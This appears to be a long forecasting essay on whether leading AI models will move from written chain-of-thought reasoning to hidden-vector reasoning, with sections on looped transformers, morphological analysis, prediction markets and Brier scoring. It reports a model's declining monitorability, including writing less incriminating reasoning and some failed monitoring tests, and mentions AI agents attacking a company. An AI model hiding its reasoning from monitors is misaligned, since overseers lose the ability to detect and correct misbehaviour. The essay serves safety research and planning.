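Recurrence over depth is more modest. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times on one token, then writes the next token as usual. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times, so each token passes through eight layers. A 100-layer network that ran all its layers four times would give each new token 400 layers of processing, however long the answer became.

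Hidden-vector reasoning means carrying reasoning from step to step without text, and only recurrence across positions does this. But writers use "neuralese" for both kinds of recurrence, which has caused much confusion.

### How much a token can carry

The main argument for hidden vectors is that text is a narrow channel. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most

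log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

which is about 7,900 times as much. *AI 2027* makes the same comparison in rounder terms and speaks of potentially more than 1,000 times as much information.

The figure for the vector is an upper limit because it counts every pattern of bits as a different message. A layer reads a vector through weighted sums of its numbers, so changing the last bit of one number will usually have no effect on later computation. The network can use only the distinctions it has learned both to write and to read, and nobody knows how many that would be in a large model.

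The figure for the token is also a maximum, since it assumes that all 100,000 tokens are equally likely. A token that the model had a one in eight chance of choosing carries only three bits. Attention already provides another channel between steps, since it lets each layer read vectors that the network computed for earlier tokens. The narrowness of the text channel matters only for results that have to travel from the last layers back to the first, and a model can send more of those by writing more tokens. The ratio of 7,900 therefore shows that there is room for improvement, but we can't use it to predict how much better a system would reason.

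### Why developers have stayed with text

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* collects six arguments for the transition and seven against. The six include the information lost in text and the growing importance of training after pretraining.

The second argument concerns training. An ordinary transformer can learn to predict every word of "This is an example" at the same time, because the text supplies the correct input for each position. With recurrence across positions, the input for the third position includes a vector that the network produces only when it has finished the second. Training must therefore process the positions in order, which is the same handicap that older recurrent networks had.

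In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own answers one token at a time, whatever its design. *Reinforcement learning scaling might incentivise hidden* argues that as this kind of training grows, the advantage of non-recurrent designs shrinks. Suppose hidden vectors make training on existing text take ten times as long but generating answers takes no longer. If existing text accounts for 90 per cent of training time, the hidden design takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 = 9.1 times as long overall. If it accounts for 30 per cent, the factor is 3.7. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation omits the time an ordinary model saves by processing its finished answers in parallel when it learns from them.) A developer could avoid most of the slowdown by adding hidden steps only after pretraining on text.

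That model would have to learn an unfamiliar way of thinking. As Astral Codex Ten points out, pretraining text contains many examples of people reasoning aloud, trying an approach and dropping it. There are no such examples of reasoning in hidden vectors. Text also helps developers find out why an agent failed, and other models, tools and people can read it.

Companies have a commercial incentive to use hidden reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, notes that it makes a model harder to distil, which means training a rival model on its outputs. The incentive is weakened because a company can also make distillation harder by reasoning in text and withholding that text. OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since its first reasoning model, partly to make distillation harder.

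### Experiments so far

The best-known test of recurrence across positions is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024 as *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They trained GPT-2, a very small model that was already old, on problems with written solutions, then replaced the written steps with hidden vectors a few at a time. On school mathematics problems, Coconut answered 34.1 per cent correctly, compared with 42.9 per cent for ordinary written reasoning and 16.5 per cent for a model that answered directly. On logic puzzles that require searching through many linked statements, Coconut scored 97.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for written reasoning.

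Hao and colleagues suggest that one vector can represent several possible next steps at once, which would help with search. But another model in the same comparison, which had learned to omit the written steps and used no hidden ones, scored 98.2 per cent on the puzzles, so the gain may have come from the gradual training rather than the vectors.

Larger experiments have mostly used recurrence over depth. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, four of which form a loop. The number of passes through the loop varied randomly during training and averaged 32, which is equivalent to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of processing. After training, users could choose the number of passes, and more passes improved the model's answers on some reasoning tests.

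Theory also gives some support to loops. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can recognise regular languages if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the text's length. This includes tracking swapped balls, which networks of fixed depth seem unable to do. Doubling the text's length adds only a constant number of loops.

However, looped models have to compete with larger ones. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a long-standing problem with looping, which is that a model with N times the parameters usually beats one that loops N times, though both use N times the computation. They report that their looped model, Loopie, overcomes this problem. Its larger version has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and loops only twice. In their tests, it clearly beat ordinary transformers trained with the same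 computation. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a method called LOOM for looping more times, but tests it on much smaller models and with texts of only 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Recurrence | Hidden steps or loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 2024 | 124 million | Across positions | 6 |
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | Over depth | 32 on average in training |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion | Over depth | 2 |
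| LOOM | 2026 | 0.1 to 1.7 billion | Over depth | More than 2 |

The largest model in the table has the fewest loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes this pattern as a sign that deeper isn't always better, though its author admits to having read little of the literature. A commenter on the post attributes Loopie's advantage to better use of memory bandwidth, which let its developers use a bigger model. That would make loops an ordinary efficiency gain. None of the larger trials shows whether recurrence across positions would work in a model of useful size.

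### What *AI 2027* predicted, and what others expected

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, places the change in March 2027. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model's written chain of thought. The model passes vectors from its late layers back to its early ones and stores its long-term memory as a bundle of vectors instead of text. Thousands of automated researchers help make the breakthrough, so the date depends on AI having already sped up AI research.

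The authors knew of no leading company that used the method in 2025. They guessed that the gain in performance was too small to justify the less efficient training. They expected better techniques and a larger share of training after pretraining to change that balance by April 2027. If they were wrong, they thought models might instead learn an artificial language that people can't follow, or developers might train chains of thought to look nice until models became good at passing messages that seem harmless. They also thought the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English.

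These alternatives are sensible, but none of them changes the architecture. If one comes true, the broader story about hidden thoughts could still be right even though the prediction about a component is wrong, so scorers should record the two separately. In the story, the company also keeps the model internal at first, so outsiders might not learn in March 2027 whether the prediction was right.

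Bettors were more sceptical about an early change. A prediction market, *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?*, stood at 18 per cent in February 2025 and 3 per cent in December. The fall is weak evidence about the longer term, because the deadline was close. If the monthly chance were constant, an 18 per cent chance over eleven months would leave about 2 per cent for the last month.

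### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. The report alarmed several safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This indirectly confirms that Astra has loops. OpenAI also denied that the model was moving to neuralese, and Pachocki promised more details of the design later.

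No frontier developer appears to have disclosed a model that passes hidden vectors across positions. Competitors may be interested in loops. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique, but this is third-hand and doesn't indicate whether either company has adopted it.

Two days after the first report, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Monitoring failed in some tests. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

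There is little evidence connecting the loops with the decline. Kahn describes looping as keeping part of the chain of thought out of the text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, disagrees. He explains that a loop adds computation before the next token, as any extra layer would, and does not suppress written reasoning. Adding loops may reduce the number of steps a model needs to write out, as may making the model larger.

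In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the decline, none of which is the architecture. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning. Pachocki has an interest in defending his company's design, but a forecaster can check the third cause by giving models problems and forbidding written steps.

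The UK AI Security Institute did this with competition mathematics. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra solved half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while the equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A separate test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* put Astra at roughly four times Sol's level and seven times GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that this kind of horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, so even the smaller, fourfold gain over Sol represents about two years of progress in one release.

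The result may show, as the forum post argues, that depth is a poor proxy for hidden reasoning, but another estimate makes the jump less surprising. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by 2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3), or about 6.2. The experiments had several confounders, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, twice the depth and better training could together produce a sevenfold gain over GPT-4 without any recurrence across positions.

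Three different changes can therefore make reasoning harder to monitor:

| Change | Does the architecture change? | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors replace text between steps | Yes | No disclosure |
| The model does more between one token and the next | Sometimes, through loops or extra layers | Reported loops, much longer horizon without written steps |
| The text becomes less informative | No | OpenAI's reported decline in monitorability |

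The UK institute also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models, although readers can generally still understand it. This finding belongs in the last row.

### Putting a number on it

A forecast needs a resolution criterion that separates these changes. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, proposed counting a system as relying mainly on text if its answers never involve more than 100,000 consecutive operations without passing through readable words. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 such operations, so a similar network could loop 250 times and still count as reasoning in text. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that a limit in the hundreds of layers guarantees very little. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth has to be very low to be useful.

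A narrower question about the mechanism avoids the dispute. By 31 December 2027, will the top publicly available model on a named index pass vectors from late to early layers across at least 100 consecutive positions, with no readable token in between? The answer should come from the developer or independent inspection. If neither is available, the question is void, because a secretive company's silence is weak evidence for "no".

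Reasoning models have dominated for about two years without such a change. Laplace's rule, extended to the remaining 15 months, gives 1 − 3/4.25, or 29 per cent. Two years is a short record, so this figure mostly reflects the lack of data.

Considering the mechanism allows a more specific estimate. I judge that there is a 40 per cent chance that by then someone shows hidden steps beating text with equal compute in a large model, and a 30 per cent chance that, if so, the leading developer puts them in its flagship before the deadline. Multiplying the two gives 12 per cent. The first probability is below one half because the published evidence for recurrence across positions is mixed and comes from a very small model. The second is low because a flagship takes time to develop, and because OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. Of the tests that apply to any candidate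 design, only theory clearly favours this one so far. Giving some weight to the base rate and more to the mechanism, I estimate a final probability of about 15 per cent.

The probability for loops over depth should be much higher, perhaps 65 per cent on the same date, since one leading model already seems to have them. Someone who asked only whether the best model will use "neuralese" could arrive at any probability between the two.

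### What safety teams should do differently

Korbak and colleagues present chain-of-thought monitoring as a promising method that still misses some misbehaviour. Kahn reports that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI said that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

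An 85 per cent chance that the leading model still reasons in text favours more work on monitors if the text stays as informative as it was. In the earlier example with three projects, raising the probability of the text-based design from 0.6 to 0.85 lifts the monitor's expected value from 6 to 8.5, compared with 4 for reviewing planned actions and 2.9 for probes. But if less informative text reduced the monitor's value under that design from 10 to less than 4.7, reviewing actions would be the better project, even if the architecture forecast came true.

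For the next year or so, then, teams have more reason to worry about the quality of the text than about its disappearance. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, lists four threats to monitorability, and only one is a shift to latent reasoning. The other three are drift away from legible English, direct training pressure on the text, and indirect training pressure on it. He recommends measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and deployment. Pachocki sees promise in monitors that read both the chain of thought and the network's internal numbers. Such monitors would remain partly useful if the text disappeared.

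Several observations would change the 15 per cent estimate. The most informative would be a model with tens of billions of parameters that used recurrence across positions and, after reinforcement learning, beat an otherwise identical text-based model at the same cost. Suppose such a result is four times as likely when the change is coming as when it isn't. The odds would then rise from 15:85 to 60:85, and the probability to 41 per cent. A well-funded attempt that failed would lower the probability.

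The details OpenAI has promised could also matter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks whether the company could increase Astra's loop count with little or no further training, and whether the design makes much greater depth natural in the next model. A yes to either would mainly raise the forecast for deep loops. How the loops store what attention reads would also matter. If a later token's first loop can read what an earlier token's last loop produced, results can travel from late to early layers across positions, and the limit on depth no longer holds. Such a design could meet the narrower criterion even though its developer described it as a looped transformer.

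Agreements between companies could lower the probability. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of how much consecutive computation a model can do without putting it into words, and Redwood wants companies to publish how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. A standard that limits hidden depth would give developers a reason to stay with text, at least in the models they release. A further fall in monitorability should change the probability very little, since all three of Pachocki's causes can operate in a model that still writes its reasoning down.

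## Giving probabilities to whole designs and scoring them

The 15 per cent estimate for hidden-vector reasoning covers a single component. Safety teams have to prepare for whole systems, which also need ways to move information between tokens and to keep what they learn. A forecaster with a probability for each component still has to work out how likely the components are to occur together, and multiplying the probabilities often gives the wrong answer.

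### Listing every combination

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis for problems that have many parts and no common unit of measurement. Analysts list the parts and the options for each, then write out every combination that takes one option from each part. They then compare the options two at a time and strike out any combination that contains a contradictory pair. Tom Ritchey, who has written extensively about the method, calls this step cross-consistency assessment. Comparing pairs saves a lot of work on large problems, because ten parts with three options each produce 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

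A forecast of the leading AI agent at the end of 2028 might cover three components:

- **Mixing tokens:** attention in every layer, attention in some layers and fixed states in the others, or fixed states in every layer.
- **Medium of reasoning:** text or hidden vectors.
- **Learning after deployment:** stored notes at most, or changes to the agent's own weights.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Every possible agent should fit exactly one of them, so the forecaster needs a rule for classifying agents that reason partly in text and partly in hidden vectors, such as the threshold of 100 consecutive hidden steps in the worked forecast. None of the 12 is contradictory. Adding a fourth component, whether a supervisor can read all the agent's lessons as text, would give 24 combinations. The forecaster could strike out six of these as contradictory because they pair fully readable lessons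 with weight updates. A combination that is merely unlikely should be kept and given a low probability.

### Components that depend on each other

Suppose the forecaster gives hidden-vector reasoning a probability of 0.2 and weight updates a probability of 0.3. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. But a company that no longer insists on readable reasoning has less reason to keep an agent's lessons readable. If hidden-vector reasoning raises the chance of weight updates to 0.6, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, twice as high.

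The other probabilities then have to change too. If the overall probability of weight updates stays at 0.3, their probability in an agent that reasons in text must be (0.3 − 0.12) / 0.8 = 0.225. A forecaster who thinks 0.3 is right for agents that reason in text should instead raise the overall probability to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.36.

The overall figure in the table is still 0.3. The probabilities for the method of mixing tokens are invented (35, 60 and 5 per cent), and the method is assumed to be independent of the other two components.

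| Reasoning and learning | Attention in every layer | Attention in some layers | Fixed states only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, notes at most | 21.7% | 37.2% | 3.1% | 62% |
| Text, weight updates | 6.3% | 10.8% | 0.9% | 18% |
| Hidden vectors, notes at most | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Hidden vectors, weight updates | 4.2% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Total | 35% | 60% | 5% | 100% |

The most likely design combines the most likely option for each component, but its probability is only 37 per cent, so a forecast of that design alone would probably be wrong.

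A forecaster can often estimate the dependence between components better by looking for a common cause. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the leading company gives up on readability. If it does, hidden vectors have a probability of 0.62 and weight updates 0.75. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.15. The overall probabilities are again 0.2 and 0.3. If the two components are independent once the company has made its decision, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.06 × 0.15, or about 0.12. The forecast now includes a reason why the components tend to occur together, which other people can dispute directly.

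### The price of detail

Every added claim makes a forecast less likely to be entirely true, unless the claim is certain. If a forecast contains five independent claims about components, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. With ten such claims, it is about 11 per cent. For five independent claims to have an 80 per cent chance of all being true, each needs a probability of about 96 per cent.

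If five claims each have an 80 per cent chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. If they are dependent, it could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent, and it reaches 80 per cent only when the claims are always true or false together. A detailed scenario in which each part explains the next may therefore deserve more than 33 per cent, but it can't be more probable than its least probable part.

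Forecasters should therefore specify only the features that affect someone's decision. A team that builds monitors for chains of thought needs the chance that the agent reasons in text, which is 62 + 18 = 80 per cent in the table, and doesn't need the columns. If the team's plan also relies on inspecting stored notes, the relevant figure is 62 per cent. Researchers whose interpretability tools trace information through attention would instead use the columns, which give a 95 per cent chance that the agent has some attention layers.

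Other features can go into conditional statements, such as "if the leading agent reasons in hidden vectors, there is a 60 per cent chance that it also updates its weights". Such a statement doesn't lower the probability of the main forecast. Forecasters score it only if the condition comes true, and a team can use it to decide what else to prepare for if the leading agent does reason this way.

### Published uses of the method

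Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied morphological analysis to the future of AI as a whole in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They used 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, competition between countries and the technical paradigm behind advanced AI. Each dimension had three or four options, and they counted about 15 million combinations. They then surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and others who follow the subject, and received 79 responses on how likely the options were and 42 on how much impact each would have.

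Few expert surveys have asked about architecture, and this one asked only in broad terms. Respondents put the likelihood of a "hybrid" paradigm above 70 per cent. The other options included the current paradigm and a new one, so "hybrid" presumably meant a combination of the two, which is much broader than a network with two kinds of layer. Respondents gave 66 per cent to an "AI ecology", in which general ability comes from many specialised systems communicating with one another. These answers date from 2022, when respondents thought general AI was most likely 20 to 40 years away, so they are poor evidence about the next few years.

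The ratings also don't work as probabilities. The three options for the arrival of general AI scored 66, 43 and 42 per cent, which add up to 151 per cent although only one can come true. To rate a pair of options, Kilian and colleagues averaged the two scores. A certain level of AI capability scored 0.51 and a competitive transition scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. If the scores were probabilities, the chance of both happening could be no higher than 0.51, the lower of the two, and it would be 0.28 if they were independent. Averages were adequate for the researchers' next step, which was to group pairs with similar scores and build four scenarios from the groups.

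They also calculated correlations between the ratings. For example, a fast transition correlated negatively with general AI taking more than 40 years. These correlations show which opinions people tend to hold together, but they can't supply a conditional probability like the 0.6 in the example above. Getting that figure requires asking respondents directly how likely the leading system is to update its own weights if it reasons in hidden vectors.

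The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used a simpler version for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* scenarios. Its team began with 25 parameters and kept 9, chosen to be as causally independent as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, so there were 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of these, or 128. For instance, the team excluded combinations with an escalating AI race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not give AI such high priority without that automation. It grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios.

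The team deliberately gave these scenarios no likelihoods. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought policymakers had more to learn from the ones with misuse. It didn't consider the omitted futures unlikely. Leaving them out makes sense in a planning exercise, but a probability forecast would have to give them some probability, or all the others would look more likely than they are.

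### The Frankle–Rush wager

Comparing probabilities with outcomes is useful only if people can later agree on what happened. A public bet between two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, shows how difficult such agreement can be even for one component. Frankle bets that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still be the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks, while Rush bets that another architecture will have taken over.

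Rush gave Potts two reasons that October for taking his side of the wager (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode*). He had been impressed by S4, the early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new. He had also been preparing a talk on how transformers had changed since 2017, and had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. The wager was on whether that would remain true for another five years.

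Rush already expected to lose the wager. He said companies plan very large training runs years in advance, so they avoid major changes to the architecture even when a better one may exist. He also thought the hardware lottery could make the transformer even harder to replace. The wager depends on what developers adopt, so Rush could lose even if he is right that a small laboratory can find a better design. He called it as much a bet about the sociology of science as about language processing.

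Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, have also estimated the outcome. The Metaculus question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* covers the same date and also concerns most language benchmarks. The combined forecast was 72 per cent from 13 people in October 2024, 90 per cent from 16 by September 2025, and 98 per cent from 19 that November.

Prices were much lower on Manifold, where people bet play money. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the wager itself, stood at 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. One trader had sold a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

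### What counts as "Transformer-like"

The wager's proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like", and Potts quickly found an unclear case. A diffusion model generates its output by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, instead of choosing one token after another, but the network that removes the noise may be a transformer. Rush wasn't sure whether such a model would count and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

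Manifold users found more cases. One reported asking Rush about models with expert layers, and he essentially answered that they count as transformers if the experts do. Another asked about hybrids of attention and state-space layers, but neither Rush nor Frankle ruled on those in the discussion. This matters because several developers have already released hybrids.

Other markets define the term at length. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do more than half of the work of moving information between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention under this rule, but state-space layers don't. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is broader and allows recurrent layers alongside attention. (A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.)

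| Leading model's design | Frankle–Rush wager | First-AGI market | Multimodal market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with expert layers | Yes, by Rush's reported ruling | Yes | Yes |
| One quarter full attention, three quarters linear attention | Unsettled | Yes | Yes |
| One quarter full attention, three quarters Mamba | Unsettled | No | Yes |
| Mamba in every layer | Probably no | No | No |

The two hybrids differ only in the type of their cheaper layers, and the mathematics gives little reason to treat them differently. Let q be the vector that an attention layer compares with the keys k of earlier tokens to weight their values v. The simplest linear attention skips the step that makes the weights add up to one, so its output is

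(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ)q

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve q, so the layer can store it as a state of fixed size and add one term for each new token. This is the state-space update rule with a matrix A that leaves the old state unchanged. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* argues that the newer sequence models are much more similar to one another than any of them is to full attention. A rule that separates linear attention from state-space layers therefore puts similar models in different categories. In ambiguous cases, the first-AGI market's rules fall back on how the developers describe their model, so the result could depend on a company's marketing.

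### How much of the gap definitions explain

If Metaculus users assume that hybrids count as transformers and Manifold users assume that they don't, they could agree about the technology and still give different probabilities. Laplace's rule, applied to attention's record as before, gives a chance of about 7 per cent that attention will be completely replaced between mid-April 2026 and the end of the year. Manifold's price of 64 per cent implied a 36 per cent chance that Frankle would lose. The definition would account for the remaining 29 points only if traders thought there was a 29 per cent chance that a hybrid would be in the lead and the two men would rule that it doesn't count as a transformer.

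Such a belief is possible, since the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs. But several other prices make it doubtful that the definition explains most of the gap:

- The multimodal market clearly accepts hybrids, yet it stood at only 63 per cent in September 2025. (Its deadline is a year later, and only ten people had traded in it.)
- Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15 per cent in April 2026, which implies an 85 per cent chance that transformers keep their lead in most major fields for a year longer than the wager requires.
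- The first-AGI market fell from 51 per cent to 44 per cent on Manifold during February 2026, although its definition stayed the same.
- The title of the Metaculus question refers to "transformer models", which sounds narrower than "Transformer-like" and should have made the probability lower if it had any effect.

The small number of participants is at least as good an explanation. A few people can move a forecast made by 19 people, and one determined trader can hold down the price in a small market. The first-AGI price also can't be used to correct the wager's price for differences in definition, because it concerns a different system at an unknown date.

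### Writing a criterion that settles disputes

Forecasters can avoid arguing about the word "transformer" by forecasting a number. For example, they could ask what share of the layers that move information between tokens will use full attention in the highest-ranked publicly available model on a named index on 1 January 2028. They could give probabilities to four answers: all, at least half but not all, some but fewer than half, and none. Readers could then add up the probabilities of the answers that fit their own definition of a transformer. The forecasters would also have to specify whether attention limited to the last few thousand tokens counts as full attention.

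A criterion should also specify which part of the design it concerns. The question about diffusion arose because a model can keep a transformer's layers while changing how it is trained and how it produces output. Naming one index is safer than referring to "most benchmarked tasks", because two people could choose different benchmarks and reach different results.

Forecasts about secret designs are harder to score. The multimodal market won't resolve until information about the architecture is available, which might never happen. The first-AGI market can resolve based on the company's description. The previous section's forecast of hidden-vector reasoning becomes void if nobody can inspect the system, which avoids guessing but may exclude some of the most important cases. If secretive companies use unusual designs more often than open ones, scores under that rule will mostly reflect how well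 forecasters predict ordinary designs, and will overstate how well they predict the leading ones. Forecasters should at least report how many of their questions became void, and for which companies.

### Scoring with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time.

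Suppose one forecaster adopts the Metaculus figure for the wager and another adopts Manifold's latest figure.

| Forecast | Score if Frankle wins | Score if Rush wins |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 | (0.98 − 0)² = 0.9604 |
| 64% | (0.64 − 1)² = 0.1296 | (0.64 − 0)² = 0.4096 |

The bold forecaster gains 0.13 relative to the cautious one if Frankle wins and loses 0.55 if Rush wins. The 98 per cent forecast has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 81 per cent, halfway between the two forecasts. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is smallest when p equals q, and the forecaster can't affect the second. People who want a good score therefore have no reason to exaggerate or hide their uncertainty.

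A single outcome can't settle which forecaster is better. A win for Frankle is only about 1.5 times as likely under the 98 per cent forecast as under the 64 per cent one (0.98 / 0.64). A win for Rush would be much more informative, because it is 18 times as likely under the 64 per cent forecast as under the 98 per cent one (0.36 / 0.02). Comparing forecasters takes many scored questions, and the comparison is fair only if they answered the same ones, since some questions are much easier than others.

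For a whole design, forecasters should score each component as well as the combination. Suppose the leading agent of 2028 has attention in some layers, reasons in text and updates its own weights. The most likely cell in the grid would be wrong. The component forecasts would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for attention, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for reasoning and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for learning, where the forecaster had given a probability of 0.7 that the agent would at most use notes. Most of the error would be in the learning forecast, so the forecaster should re-examine the argument that companies will want readable lessons.

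### Forecasts that resolve too late

The first-AGI market could run until 2049, and forecasters need feedback well before then to improve. They can get it by adding questions that resolve earlier.

They might ask the same thing for an earlier date. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast that transformers would still lead in January 2027 was 72 per cent, and the forecast on a similar question about December 2025 was 85 per cent. If transformers can't regain the lead once they lose it, and the difference in wording doesn't matter, these figures imply a 0.72 / 0.85 = 85 per cent chance that transformers still lead in January 2027 if they lead in December 2025. A forecaster who gave both probabilities and then saw transformers still leading in December 2025 should have moved from 72 to about 85 per cent, and would have needed other evidence to reach 98.

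Earlier questions are a useful test of forecasters only if the forecasts were made while the answer was still uncertain. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) stood at 97 per cent in mid-December 2025, less than three weeks before it closed. The rules also made a yes more likely, because a new architecture had to be at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks to count, and a tie would resolve to yes. A correct forecast at that point would be almost no evidence that someone can predict architectures, while one made two years earlier would be much stronger evidence.

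An interim indicator can also be a step towards the predicted design. The best indicators are events to which people with different long-term forecasts give very different probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks it 70 per cent likely that the leading agents of 2032 will update their own weights, and Ben thinks it 20 per cent likely. As an indicator, they agree to use whether one of the three largest AI companies will, by the end of 2027, sell an agent that changes its weights while working for a single customer. Ann gives this a probability of 40 per cent, and Ben 5 per cent.

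Someone who trusted them equally at first should give Ann's view a weight of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89 per cent if such a product appears, and 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 39 per cent if it doesn't. The product's absence is weaker evidence because Ann also thought it probably wouldn't appear so soon.

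## What these forecasts cost and how earlier ones turned out

A forecaster with a dozen questions about future agents can look for a trend or survey to answer each one, or first build a model of how the agents will work. Getting the first answer takes much longer with a model, because it has to be built first. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth explains when the extra work is worthwhile.

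### Paying for gears in advance

Most people solve a maze by following a path while it seems to approach the exit and turning back at a dead end. Wentworth suggests looking instead for a long chain of connected walls with only one gap. The shortest path between any two points either starts and ends on the same side of the chain or goes through the gap. Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, so it's only worth doing for someone who needs many routes through the same maze and can reuse the chain for each one.

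Suppose a model takes F days to build, and each question then takes g days with the model and b days without it. The model saves time once the number of questions exceeds

F / (b − g)

In an example with invented figures, the model takes 60 days to build and cuts the time spent on each question from 7 days to 2, so the forecaster recovers the building time after 12 questions.

Wentworth also expects gears to remain useful when conditions change. In his marketing example, a company that refinances car loans can test hundreds of advertisements and keep the ones that work, or study credit records to learn how borrowers behave. The tests are cheaper and directly useful, but the company has to repeat them whenever it advertises somewhere new. Its findings about borrowers are more likely to stay true, and may suggest an advertisement nobody had thought to test.

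He also describes an experiment in which groups adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They found good settings by trial and error but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. AI developers can tune a design in the same way without learning why it works, and a forecaster can then learn little from their results about which designs will suit a new kind of chip.

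Only some gears-level knowledge about AI is permanent, although Wentworth says that such knowledge tends to be. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on what a fixed-depth network can compute will still hold in ten years, but an estimate of how much a company will pay to keep reasoning readable may be out of date after one product launch. If the forecaster in the example has to spend 20 days a year repairing the model, they must use it on four more questions a year to make up the time.

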